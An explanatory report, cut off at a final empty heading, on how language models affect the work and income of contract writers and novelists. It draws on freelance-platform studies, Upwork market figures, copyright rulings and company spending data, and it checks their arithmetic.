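# Which writing jobs language models displace: contract writing and novels compared

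## How writers are paid, and the ways a language model can cost them work

Large language models are programs that learn the patterns of language from very large collections of text and generate new text on request. They reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Anyone could then get a product description or a press release within seconds, and later models can draft a whole novel. Professional writers therefore compete with software on nearly every kind of text they sell. How much this competition threatens them depends a good deal on how they earn money, and contract writers and novelists earn it in very different ways.

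### Selling to one client, selling to many readers

Contract writing is writing done to a client's order for a fee, usually without the writer's name on it. It includes web articles, marketing copy, product descriptions, and ghostwritten speeches and books. Some of this work is sold through online platforms such as Upwork. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes how hiring works there. The client posts a job, usually with a clear timeline or a well-defined deliverable, and offers a fixed sum or an hourly rate. Freelancers bid, the two sides negotiate, and the client hires one or more of them.

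The client picks the writer and decides whether the text is good enough. Ratings from earlier clients help a freelancer win work and charge more for it, so a contract writer does have a reputation, but only among clients. A shopper who reads a description of a kettle doesn't know who wrote it. Clients also tend to judge the text by practical results, such as whether a page brings in visitors or an email sells anything.

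Creative authorship means writing one's own books, here chiefly novels, and living off the income from them. A novelist with a publisher typically gets an advance up front, then royalties, a share of each sale, once those add up to more than the advance. A self-published novelist uploads the book to a store such as Amazon and receives a share of each sale directly. Many also enrol their books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, which pays authors from a shared fund according to how many pages subscribers read. Authors usually write a book before anyone has ordered it, and their income then depends on how many readers choose it. This is also true at publishing houses, although agents and editors first select which books to publish. The author's name matters because buyers can't judge a novel before reading it, and having enjoyed the author's previous book is about the best evidence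 they can get.

Readers also want different things from the two kinds of text. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a copyright suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's language models, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California compared what readers want from a news article and from a novel. They want the article to describe an event clearly, accurately and concisely. With a novel, they may care about tone, style, plot, characters and thematic depth, and perhaps about whether a person wrote it.

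Contract writing and novel writing overlap. A ghostwriter may write a whole novel for a flat fee, and many novelists also write advertising copy.

### Where the losses can come from

Language models displace human writers when they reduce those writers' work or income, even if no one formally eliminates a job. The most obvious case is a client replacing a writer with a model, but displacement can also happen without this.

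Economists call it substitution when a buyer who would have paid a writer uses a model to produce the same text. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, describes people who once went to Upwork or Fiverr to have a speech polished and now use ChatGPT. This kind of substitution requires a buyer who orders a particular text and can judge whether the result is good enough. Contract writing always has such a buyer. Novel readers mostly don't commission novels, so the nearest equivalent in fiction would be a publisher that stopped buying manuscripts and generated its own.

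A firm's incentive to replace a writer with a language model depends on what else the writer does. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that a firm pays a cost to bring AI into its work but saves the whole wage only when the last task in a job is automated. A model that takes over one task can eliminate a one-task job, but in a job with twenty tasks the firm still needs a person for the other nineteen. The article contrasts truck drivers with management consultants, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to writing. A freelancer who receives a brief and sends back 800 words has something close to a one-task job. A copywriter who also interviews the client's customers, plans the campaign and answers for the results has several tasks, and may even gain from a model because time saved on drafting can go into the rest of the job.

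Writers can also lose paid hours when they use the models themselves. Brookings cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which AI tools raised people's productivity on writing tasks. A freelancer who works twice as fast at the old price per article earns twice as much per hour, but only until competitors with the same tools start charging less. How the total amount of work then changes depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

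Suppose that productivity doubles and competition passes the whole saving on to clients, so that the price of a text halves. If *e* stays constant over that range, clients buy 2^*e* times as many texts. Each text takes half as long to write, so total hours of paid work change by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{e}}{2} = 2^{\,e-1}$$

With *e* = 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, so hours fall by 29%. With *e* = 1.5 it is about 1.41, so hours rise by 41%. With *e* = 1 hours don't change. In all these cases hourly earnings stay the same, because writers produce twice as many texts per hour at half the price, so the trade's total income changes by the same percentage as hours. If writers had the bargaining power to limit the price cut to 25%, then at *e* = 0.5 hours would fall by 42%, but hourly earnings would rise by 50%, and total income would drop by only 13%.

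How *e* varies between kinds of text is conjecture. A shop with 400 products needs about 400 product descriptions, and a company needs one annual report, however cheap they become, so demand for these is probably inelastic (low *e*). Demand for search-traffic articles, variants of an advertisement and social media posts looks more elastic, because a client can always use more of them. Total demand for novels is probably not very elastic, since reading time is limited and someone who reads one book a month will not read two because the price has halved. But one romance can substitute for another, so demand for a single title may respond sharply to the prices of similar books.

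The formula assumes that a person still works on every extra text. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this condition explicit, stating that cheaper output expands an occupation when demand is price-elastic and technology cannot easily replace the human part of the work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with either AI workers or people. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula gives 41% more hours, unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. The rise is only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8, because firms grow enough to put the AI workers into new positions and people mostly keep theirs. The simulated firms are generic, so these figures are not a forecast for writing, but they suggest that where a language model can write the whole text, demand may have to be far more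 elastic than 1.5 for writers to keep their work.

Novelists face a different danger, dilution, in which so many new works compete for readers that the average work earns less, even though no buyer has dismissed anyone. The US Copyright Office, in a report quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reaching the market and reducing sales of the human-written romances on which the AI had trained. The fuller passage in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy* adds that audiences would have more trouble finding an author's work and that royalty pools can also suffer. In Kindle Unlimited, for example, if the fund stays fixed and machine-written books increase the number of pages subscribers read by a tenth, the rate per page falls by about 9% for everyone, including authors who have lost no readers.

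The judge in the Meta case, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, expected dilution to be very uneven. The judge thought AI-generated books would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. This prediction was not based on data. The thirteen authors who sued offered no empirical evidence of lost sales, and they lost the case. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Meta's model Llama 3. That is weak reassurance, because most of the thirteen were famous, and the judge thought famous authors were the least at risk.

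The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* calls dilution a fringe theory under which an excess of creative work counts as a harm. That may be a good objection to making dilution a ground for copyright claims, but authors can lose income in ways the law does not recognise. Economists have since measured whether authors are losing sales in Amazon's ebook market.

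Authors also live on supporting income from copywriting, journalism, editing, teaching or events while they write books. Clementine Collett, who surveyed British novelists for the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, says that most authors cannot live on novels alone, and that freelance copywriting and translation are "rapidly drying up" because of generative AI. If that is right, novelists lose income when a language model replaces contract writing, and this can push them out of fiction even if the model writes no fiction itself.

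Finally, a text can lose value whether a person or a model wrote it. A website pays for an article on removing wine stains because the article draws visitors, who then see advertisements or buy something. When a search engine writes its own answer from such pages and shows it above the links, fewer people have a reason to click, and the next article is worth less to the site. News publishers have complained most forcefully about this. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), The New York Times welcomed the Copyright Office's findings on the harm to publishers from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and writes an answer from them. Any informational text is vulnerable, including some books (the judge in the Meta case mentioned gardening guides). Novels are much less vulnerable because their readers are not paying for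 a plot summary.

### What exposure scores leave out

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to rank occupations by how language models might affect them. The team took some 19,000 work tasks from a US government database and had people and GPT-4 rate each one separately. A task counted as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. The main measure gave full weight to tasks that ChatGPT alone could speed up that much, and half weight to tasks that needed additional software. Based on the human ratings, "writers and authors" scored 82.5%, the second highest of any occupation.

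Eloundou and colleagues said plainly that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, though people have often read figures like this as the share of a job that will disappear. A score of 82.5% is equally compatible with the 29% fall in hours and the 41% rise, because it doesn't measure demand. It also rates tasks one at a time, so it misses dilution and vanishing search traffic, which both reach the writer through the market. Evans makes the same point about taxis in *Predicting AI job exposure*. An estimate of their "smartphone exposure" in 2005 might have included more efficient dispatch, but not Uber, which changed the whole job.

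The rating instructions also treated quality as equal if the person receiving the text "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". That seems a fair test for a product description, but it is a problem for novels, because the raters had to assume whether readers would notice or care, which is a large part of what anyone would want to find out.

The occupational categories also make the two trades hard to compare. In the task database, nearly all the sample job titles under O*NET OnLine's *Writers and Authors* are for copywriters and web content writers, so the 82.5% mostly describes contract writing. Novelists have a separate entry, O*NET OnLine's *Poets, Lyricists and Creative Writers*. The human raters gave that entry 68.8%, but on a stricter measure that counted only what ChatGPT could speed up alone, so the two numbers cannot be used to rank the trades. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics'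 *Writers and Authors* puts both trades in one occupation, with 140,300 jobs in 2025, median pay of $76,910 and a projected loss of just 500 jobs by 2035. Growth in novel writing could offset a large loss of copywriting jobs in that total. Many of these writers are also self-employed, and Eloundou and colleagues note that the Bureau's wage data mostly miss self-employed workers.

### Two predictions

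The usual expectation is that language models will displace routine work first. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says that jobs made of repetitive, predictable tasks are more vulnerable than those that require creativity and judgment. Stephany applies this to freelancers, arguing that demand is at risk for narrow tasks that clients can describe exactly and compare easily, such as basic copywriting, while people who sell a combination of skills fare better. Studies of freelance platforms have found falling demand for writers. By the same reasoning, novelists would be fairly safe, and literary novelists the safest.

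Others think cheap books can hurt novelists even if they aren't as good as the novelists' own. Tracy Chevalier, who wrote *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, told the University of Cambridge that readers would probably buy cheaper AI novels "the way we buy machine-made jumpers" instead of hand-knitted ones. Two-thirds of the novelists, agents and publishing staff in Collett's survey thought romance authors were "extremely threatened". That is a forecast by worried people, but it fits the judge's guess about genre fiction.

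These predictions differ on how good a model's text must be to harm writers. If substitution is what matters, a writer is safe as long as the buyer can see that the model's text is worse. Under dilution, even mediocre books can harm writers if there are enough of them to take up some of the reading time, search results or royalty fund that would otherwise have gone to human authors.

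## Freelance platforms: job postings and earnings after ChatGPT

If clients replace contract writers with language models, the effect should appear first on freelance platforms. A client who buys one article at a time can simply stop buying, whereas a company that employs a copywriter must end a contract, often pay severance, and still have someone do the job's other tasks. Platforms also keep records that researchers can collect, such as each job's posting date, required skills and expected length, and many freelancers' past jobs. The Brookings article on freelancing uses Upwork for reasons like these. It adds that freelance jobs are probably easier than most to hand over to AI because they are short and well defined, so a loss of 20% on a platform doesn't imply a loss of 20% among salaried writers.

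### Separating ChatGPT from everything else

Most of the academic studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Counting writing jobs before and after November 2022 can't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because demand for freelancers changes for many reasons.

Take an invented platform where clients post 1,000 writing jobs and 500 video-editing jobs a week before ChatGPT, and 800 and 550 a year later. Writing has fallen by 20% and video editing has grown by 10%. If writing would otherwise have grown as fast as video editing, it would have reached 1,100 posts, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between 800 and 1,100:

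$$\frac{800/1000}{550/500}-1=\frac{0.8}{1.1}-1\approx-27\%$$

The 27% estimate assumes that, without ChatGPT, writing jobs would have followed the same trend as video editing jobs. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release. The estimate is too high if video editing boomed for reasons that didn't affect writing, and too low if AI also took some of the editing work. Writers on this platform have 20% fewer jobs than a year ago, while the 27% is the estimated drop relative to what would have happened without ChatGPT.

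### Which writing jobs disappeared

The best-known estimate comes from *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024). The study began with an anecdote that Zhu recounts for Imperial College London. Ghostwriters in Kenya had long made a living writing essays for students in the United States, but within a few months of ChatGPT's release the students were using it instead. To find out who else was losing work, the three economists collected 1,725,587 job posts from a large freelancing platform, dated July 2021 to July 2023. The posts came from 61 countries, according to Mediabistro. The economists compared automation-prone jobs (writing and various kinds of coding) with more manual ones, such as data entry and video editing.

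Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts had fallen by 21% relative to the manual ones. Writing posts fell by about 30% and coding posts by about 20%. The final version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, in *Management Science*, adds that competition among freelancers increased and that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and better paid. Zhu describes the rise in pay as very slight and suspects that AI had replaced the simpler, shorter jobs. In that case, average pay can rise even if nobody is paid more for the same work. For example, if a platform loses its $30 product blurbs and keeps its $300 reports, its average price rises even though the person who wrote the blurbs is out of work.

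In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted over three million job posts from an online platform into 116 clusters according to the skills clients asked for. They then used GPT-4o to help label each cluster by what ChatGPT could do at its release. They classed twelve clusters, mostly writing and translation, as substitutable, meaning that a non-expert using a language model could do the job about as well as an expert. They compared these with 45 clusters in which a model gave only limited help.

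Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the comparison group, whose own posts rose by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues add these two percentages to get an outright fall of 7%, but the changes should be multiplied. This gives 0.76 × 1.17, or about 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. More than half of the measured effect is therefore growth in other freelance work that writers and translators missed.

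The losses varied a great deal by task:

| Kind of work | Change in posts relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| "About us" pages for websites | −59% |
| Real estate texts | −52% |
| Translation, Western European languages | −23% |
| Blog content (the largest cluster) | −20% |
| Fiction, editing, scripts for explainer videos | no significant fall |

An "about us" page is short and formulaic, and the client already knows the facts in it, so checking a model's draft takes a minute. Demand for such pages is probably also less elastic than demand for blog posts, which would help explain the gap between 59% and 20%. But the gap could equally reflect how well ChatGPT wrote each kind of text in 2023. Teutloff and colleagues warn that estimates for single clusters are noisy and advise trusting only the top and bottom of the ranking.

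Fiction jobs apparently didn't fall with other writing jobs, or not by enough to detect. They are also contract work, since a client commissions the text for a fee, but the content is creative. This suggests that whether a writer is replaceable depends on the kind of text as well as on being hired by a client. However, the data end in September 2023, when language models still struggled to keep a long story consistent, so the result may not hold for models that can draft a whole novel.

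Postings seem to have fallen most for short jobs. Among jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less, which made up about half of the total, posts for substitutable work fell by 25% relative to the comparison group. For longer jobs, the estimated declines range from 6% to 13%, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Posts seeking novices fell by 17% and posts seeking veterans by 26%, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the two declines differ.

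### How 30% and 2% can both be right

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked freelancers rather than job posts. They used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare those who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly number of jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. These Upwork results, which the Brookings article summarises, look small beside a 30% fall in writing posts.

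Part of the gap arises because the total number of jobs can fall much more than the number of jobs per writer. Suppose 500 writers share 1,000 jobs, two each. If the jobs fall to 700 and 140 writers leave, the remaining 360 have 1.94 jobs each, only 3% fewer than before. Hui and colleagues' data include only freelancers with an active profile in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing.

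The comparison groups differ too. Demirci and colleagues used manual-intensive jobs as their baseline, while Hui and colleagues used a wider range of occupations. ChatGPT may also have affected some of those occupations, so Hui and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. They also counted editors among the affected freelancers, although Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in editing. Hui and colleagues' data stop five months after ChatGPT's release, compared with eight months for Demirci and colleagues.

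The biggest reason may be that the 2% isn't really a percentage of jobs. Hui and colleagues also report that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level, and that writers who did find work had 4.7% fewer jobs. The total number of jobs is the number of writers with work multiplied by the jobs each of them gets. If the first falls by 10% and the second by 4.7%, the total falls by about 14%:

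$$0.90\times0.953\approx0.86$$

The number of jobs can't have fallen by only 2%. The discrepancy comes from the months in which a writer had no work. Economists usually estimate percentage changes with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which turns 0 jobs into 0 and 1 job into 0.88. If 1.2 in every 100 writers lose their only job of the month, the average of this function falls by about 0.011, which looks like a 1% loss. But only about 12 in 100 would have had a job that month, so the actual loss is about 10% of the work.

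The earnings figure has the same weakness. The same multiplication gives a fall in earnings of about 15%, although the estimate of earnings among writers with work is very noisy. These are rough calculations from the paper's components. Still, missing freelancers and different comparison groups can explain a gap between 30% and 14% much more easily than a gap between 30% and 2%.

Hui and colleagues found no sign that highly rated or high-earning freelance writers lost less work or income than others, and some sign that they lost more. They estimated an additional loss of 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of income for each 1% increase in past earnings. That can't be right, since a writer who had earned 60% more than a colleague would then lose more than 100% of their income. Most likely the figures are for each one-unit increase in the natural log of past earnings. A writer who had earned ten times as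 much as another would then lose an additional 4% or so of income.

*Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), an announcement by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says that top performers were "hit hardest". The paper itself calls the evidence suggestive, and its income estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The way the paper treats months without work could also produce the pattern by itself. In the transformed numbers, a 10% loss shows up almost fully for a busy freelancer but hardly at all for someone who works twice a year. It is safer to conclude that successful writers were affected too than that they were affected most.

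### More applicants for harder jobs

Writers who stayed faced more competition. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per post in the substitutable clusters rose about 22% relative to the comparison group, almost entirely because there were fewer posts. The total number of applications hardly changed.

In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) analyzed job posts, bids and completed transactions on a prominent platform between September 2021 and August 2023. The numbers of jobs, clients, bids and transactions all fell in text and programming markets relative to unaffected markets. Clients set higher initial budgets for the remaining jobs, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that those jobs were more complex. But the prices clients finally paid stayed about the same because more freelancers bid for each job.

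If that reading is right, writers were doing harder work for the same price, which amounts to a pay cut. It would also qualify the higher pay that Demirci and colleagues report. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in clients' budgets, although their best estimate is a fall of 12%. The studies don't agree on whether pay rose or fell, but all of them find that the amount of work shrank.

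Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, offer an explanation of why the same software helps some freelancers and hurts others. On the platform they studied, translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. When they added eleven more markets, writing went the same way as translation. Their explanation uses a Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which each seller decides how much to supply. In its textbook form there are *n* identical freelancers, *a* is the most any client would pay for a job, *c* is what a job costs the freelancer in time and effort, and each freelancer's profit is

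$$\left(\frac{a-c}{n+1}\right)^{2}$$

AI lowers *c* because jobs take less time, but it also lowers *a* because clients can do more of the work themselves. Freelancers gain as long as *c* falls faster than *a*. Qiao and colleagues argue that every occupation has an inflection point, a level of AI performance beyond which *a* falls faster and each further improvement hurts freelancers. When they compared the first ChatGPT with the release of GPT-4, some markets had moved from gains to losses and none had moved the other way. Two releases are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the argument holds, writing had already crossed the point with the first ChatGPT, and better models won't bring the work back.

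One study appears to contradict the evidence of decline. Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans analysed about 6.6 million monthly records of 312,143 freelancers on a leading platform. Knowledge at Wharton reports that total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT's release, but freelancers who had been active at least three months earlier submitted 51% to 62% fewer applications, and the drop lasted for nearly a year.

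The steady totals cover every kind of work on the platform. Demand for copywriting and translation fell, and freelancers in those fields were far more likely than others to move into new categories. Liu and colleagues found that writers also moved into programming, and those who managed it lost less than the rest. These moves make displacement harder to see in the totals, because a copywriter who switches to simple coding jobs and earns the same shows no loss of income.

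The fall in applications is also weaker evidence of lost work than its size suggests. Applications don't measure how many jobs freelancers get, and any group of freelancers chosen at one date will apply less over time because some find salaried work or stop freelancing. ChatGPT probably sped up this decline, but it is unlikely to account for the whole 51% to 62% fall.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

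None of these academic datasets extends much past autumn 2023. Evidence for later years comes from Upwork and from firms that count its job posts.

Writing posts on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* attributes the figure only to an independent analysis of 2.2 million posts, which Mediabistro identifies as the *Vollna Upwork Market Report*. Writing fell the most of the twelve categories, but eleven of them declined and the market as a whole shrank by about 9%. Relative to that market, writing posts fell by about 25% (0.68/0.91 ≈ 0.75). The academic studies try to separate AI from other causes, but this year-on-year count can't because it has no matched comparison group.

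People can easily confuse this figure with an older one. The research site Bloomberry counted Upwork posts after ChatGPT's release, and AI Sidequest's *Huge drop in writing jobs* reports that writing posts fell 33% while total listings rose. Shibu's *AI Is Impacting Jobs. Here Are the Gigs Affected the Most* puts the sample at more than five million jobs. If both counts are right, writing posts fell by about a third twice, first in a growing market and then in a shrinking one. But the counts come from two different firms and can't safely be combined, so the total loss since 2022 remains uncertain.

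Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) gives a milder account but doesn't contradict the decline. It reported that AI was still replacing simple, low-value jobs in content writing and in sales and marketing copywriting. Upwork stressed that the affected categories make up a very small part of the total value of work on the platform. Work in these categories can still be a freelancer's whole income.

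Later that year, Upwork (2025) reported in a monthly series on US hiring that demand for content writing rose 15% in August, which it attributed to high-value work. This is compatible with a 32% annual fall in posts, because demand can rise in one month and still be well below the previous year's level.

According to index.vn, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that about 10% of the value of work on the platform was at risk from AI, down from 11% a year before, and that the pressure was greatest in contracts under $500. The share at risk can fall because some losses have already happened, since jobs that clients have handed to a language model no longer count towards Upwork's volume.

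The decline then spread to all twelve job categories on Upwork. Ovcharenko (2026), in *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, counted 448,118 posts between April and June, 14.2% fewer than in the previous quarter and 27% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Ovcharenko founded GigRadar, which sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs and can see how often clients reply to its customers. The share of writing proposals that got a reply fell from 9.4% to 5.2%, or from about two in twenty to one in twenty, the largest fall in any category. Some of that drop will disappear as late replies come in, and GigRadar's customers are mostly agencies, not individual writers.

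Ovcharenko also found that work a freelancer delivers as a file fell by 19.9% in the quarter, while work that needs a live person, such as telephone sales, fell by only 1.6%. This difference looks like an effect of AI. Other results fit less well with the usual account that AI replaces cheap, entry-level work first. Jobs above $5,000 fell by 18.8% and jobs under $100 by 12.2%, and posts asking for experts fell faster than posts for beginners. In Vollna's figures for 2025, however, entry-level projects shrank from 15% of posts to under 9%. Both sets of figures cover all job categories, so neither establishes whether cheap or expensive writing is disappearing faster.

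### Other possible causes

A general slump in demand for freelancers can't explain the early losses. Companies hired freelancers heavily during the pandemic, and demand might have fallen back after 2022 even without ChatGPT, but in the data of Teutloff and colleagues, the comparison group grew by 17% while writing and translation shrank. The groups had moved almost in parallel before ChatGPT's release, and when the researchers tested a false release date of May 2022, they found no effect.

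The pattern of losses also suggests that language models were the cause. Translation between Western European languages, which the models handle well, fell more than translation involving Arabic or Hebrew, a difference that the aftereffects of the pandemic are unlikely to explain. Hui and colleagues found nearly identical losses among designers after image generators appeared in spring 2022, so a shock specific to November 2022 would not easily explain both declines. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts fell more in the kinds of work for which more people searched for ChatGPT on Google.

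For 2025 and 2026, the general economy is a more serious alternative explanation. AI writing tools can't be the only cause when every category declines. Ovcharenko notes that in the second quarter of 2026, posts from France fell by 31% and from Britain by 18%, while posts from Pakistan rose by 6%. Ovcharenko thinks tariffs, energy prices and interest rates explain this pattern better than AI does. Faster adoption of AI in richer countries could produce a similar pattern, so the differences between countries don't settle the cause, but they are a good reason not to attribute the whole 27% decline to AI.

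Platform fees can explain much less. Teutloff and colleagues could not rule out that their platform changed its prices around the time of ChatGPT's release, though its web traffic stayed about constant. According to GigRadar's *Upwork Market Report 2026* (2026), Upwork replaced its flat 10% freelancer fee in May 2025 with a variable fee of up to 15%, with basic content writing at the top rate. A writer paying 15% has to charge about 5.9% more to keep the same income (0.90/0.85 ≈ 1.059). For that alone to cut writing posts by 25% relative to the market, clients would have to post about 5% fewer jobs for every 1% increase in price. The new fee may have contributed somewhat to the decline, but it applied for only part of the year.

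The hardest explanation to test is that clients still pay writers but find them elsewhere. Hui and colleagues cite research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes, but it was published in 2017, before ChatGPT's release. Clients have not simply moved from Upwork to its main rival, Fiverr. The Financial Express reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell from 4.3 million in late 2022 to 3.1 million in December 2025, although those who stayed spent more each.

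Job posts may have fallen partly because clients are keeping the same freelancers for longer. SQ Magazine puts the total value of work on Upwork at about $4.0 billion in both 2024 and 2025, so clients spent roughly as much while posting fewer jobs. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours in 2026. A client who used to post ten separate articles may now keep one writer for months, which would appear as nine fewer posts. But in content writing and copywriting, Upwork reported falling earnings as well as replacement by AI, so longer contracts didn't make up for the lost jobs there. Company spending records, unlike platform data, can show whether clients who left now pay AI companies or hire writers directly.

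## Company budgets and the falling value of a freelancer's experience

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) studies company spending using records from Ramp, which employs Stevens and sells software for managing business spending. The records cover firms' card purchases and the bills they pay by bank transfer. The firms in the sample were active on Ramp in 2021 and bought something on a freelance marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Stevens tracked their payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic, until the third quarter of 2025. The study didn't trace payments to individual freelancers, so a firm that hired its Upwork writer directly looks the same as one that stopped using writers.

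Marketplaces received 0.66% of these firms' total spending in late 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing there in spring 2025. Some of the fall in share reflects bigger budgets, because dollar spending on marketplaces didn't begin to shrink steadily until around the third quarter of 2024. The money spent on AI also can't have come mainly from freelancers, because marketplaces lost 0.52 percentage points of total spending, less than a fifth of what the AI companies gained.

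Ramp's *AI's first substitution* describes the firms that spent nothing as having "stopped entirely", but Stevens checked only one quarter, and a firm that hires a freelancer once a year could easily have skipped it. Firms also drop suppliers for ordinary reasons. If 21% of clients left each year and never came back, about half would be gone after three years (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Without an earlier group of firms for comparison, we can't tell how much of this turnover is new. A sample fixed in 2022 also leaves out clients who arrived later. Upwork (2025) reported that the total value of work on its platform grew by 2% in the quarter when the marketplace share at Ramp's firms was 0.14%.

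### How much AI replaces a dollar of freelance work

To connect the two trends, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that heavy users of freelancers had the most to gain from trying AI. Stevens then used difference-in-differences, with the lightest users as the comparison group.

By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplace share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users, and had raised their AI share by 0.8 points more. They had also started buying AI earlier. Stevens divides the AI increase by the marketplace cut and reports $0.03 of new AI spending for every dollar cut. For the next group, the figure is $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies within this tenfold range.

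The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, not $0.03. The paper also says that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper, which corresponds to a ratio of $0.04 to $0.05. A ratio of $0.03 would make it 33 times cheaper, and $0.30 only about three times. The gap between $0.03 and $0.05 may come from the simulation Stevens used to estimate the ratio, but the paper doesn't explain it.

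A bigger problem is that the two groups raised their AI spending by similar amounts. The next group cut its marketplace share by only 2 points, so a ratio of $0.30 implies that its AI share rose by about 0.6 points. The heaviest users' AI share rose by 0.8 points, though their marketplace cut was more than seven times as large. The gap between $0.03 and $0.30 therefore comes almost entirely from how much freelance spending fell. Companies could still have been replacing freelancers with AI, since a cheap subscription can produce almost any amount of text. But the same gap would appear if much of the fall among the heaviest users had nothing to do with AI.

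The drop in spending among the heaviest users of freelancers may reflect a return to normal. Imagine a firm that normally spends 55% of its budget on freelancers but spent 80% during a large project from autumn 2021 to summer 2022. Stevens would count it among the heaviest users, because its share was above 75%, and that share would fall by 25 points when the project ended, with or without ChatGPT. The heaviest users did spend significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending may already have been falling. Stevens acknowledges this possible trend and replies that the later drop was much larger and lasted, though a return to normal spending would last too.

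The ratio also overstates the saving because Stevens couldn't observe most of the costs of doing the work in-house. Suppose a client used to pay $100 for an article and now pays $5 for a model, plus $40 for an hour of an employee's time to write the instructions, check the facts and post the text. The client saves 55%, but counting only the price of the model would put the saving at 95%. Stevens also left out payments to Google, Microsoft and Meta because Ramp couldn't separate their AI products from everything else they sell.

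The records don't show what kind of work the freelancers did, which is their main limitation as evidence about contract writing. Marketplaces also sell programming, design and consulting. Upwork has said that the writing categories where AI is replacing people make up a very small part of the value of work on its platform. If the same is true of Ramp's firms, most of the 79% fall in their marketplace share must have come from other kinds of work.

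The paper carelessly dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November, but the error is harmless here because both dates fall in the same quarter. Another minor reason for caution is that Ramp promotes its spending data with studies like this one. In its post, Ramp also says that AI "will create more roles than it destroys", which the study didn't test.

The most useful result is probably that firms that relied heavily on freelancers adopted AI sooner and went on to spend more on it. We would expect this if firms were replacing freelancers with AI, but it could also mean that firms comfortable hiring strangers online are quick to try new software in general. The study makes the platform evidence on writing somewhat more believable, but we can't tell from it how many dollars of writing a dollar of AI replaces.

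### Why a client might stop caring who does the work

Many clients still hire writers, but AI may change which writers they choose and how much they will pay for experience. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) describes how technology can lower pay without removing any jobs. When a firm standardizes a task, the result depends less on who performs it, so workers become easier to replace and lose bargaining power. This process, commoditization, differs from automation because the firm still needs a person for every task.

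In their model, the output of a job is

$$A = z^{s}\,\omega^{1-s}$$

where *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *ω* is how good the worker is at this particular job, and *s* is the share of tasks in which the technology determines the result. Compare two writers, one of whom is twice as good at the job. With no standardization (*s* = 0), the better writer produces twice as much value. At *s* = 0.5 the advantage is 41%, and at *s* = 0.9 it is only 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). A client in the last situation has little reason to pay the better writer much more.

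Fukui and colleagues built the model to explain low wages in services such as retail and fast food, not the effects of AI. Its prediction about wages depends on employers having permanent positions that they can easily refill, which a client who wants one article doesn't have. But its idea that a tool can shrink the difference between a good worker and an average one still applies to freelance writing. Experiments in which AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones suggest that language models may do this.

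### Measuring what gets a freelancer hired

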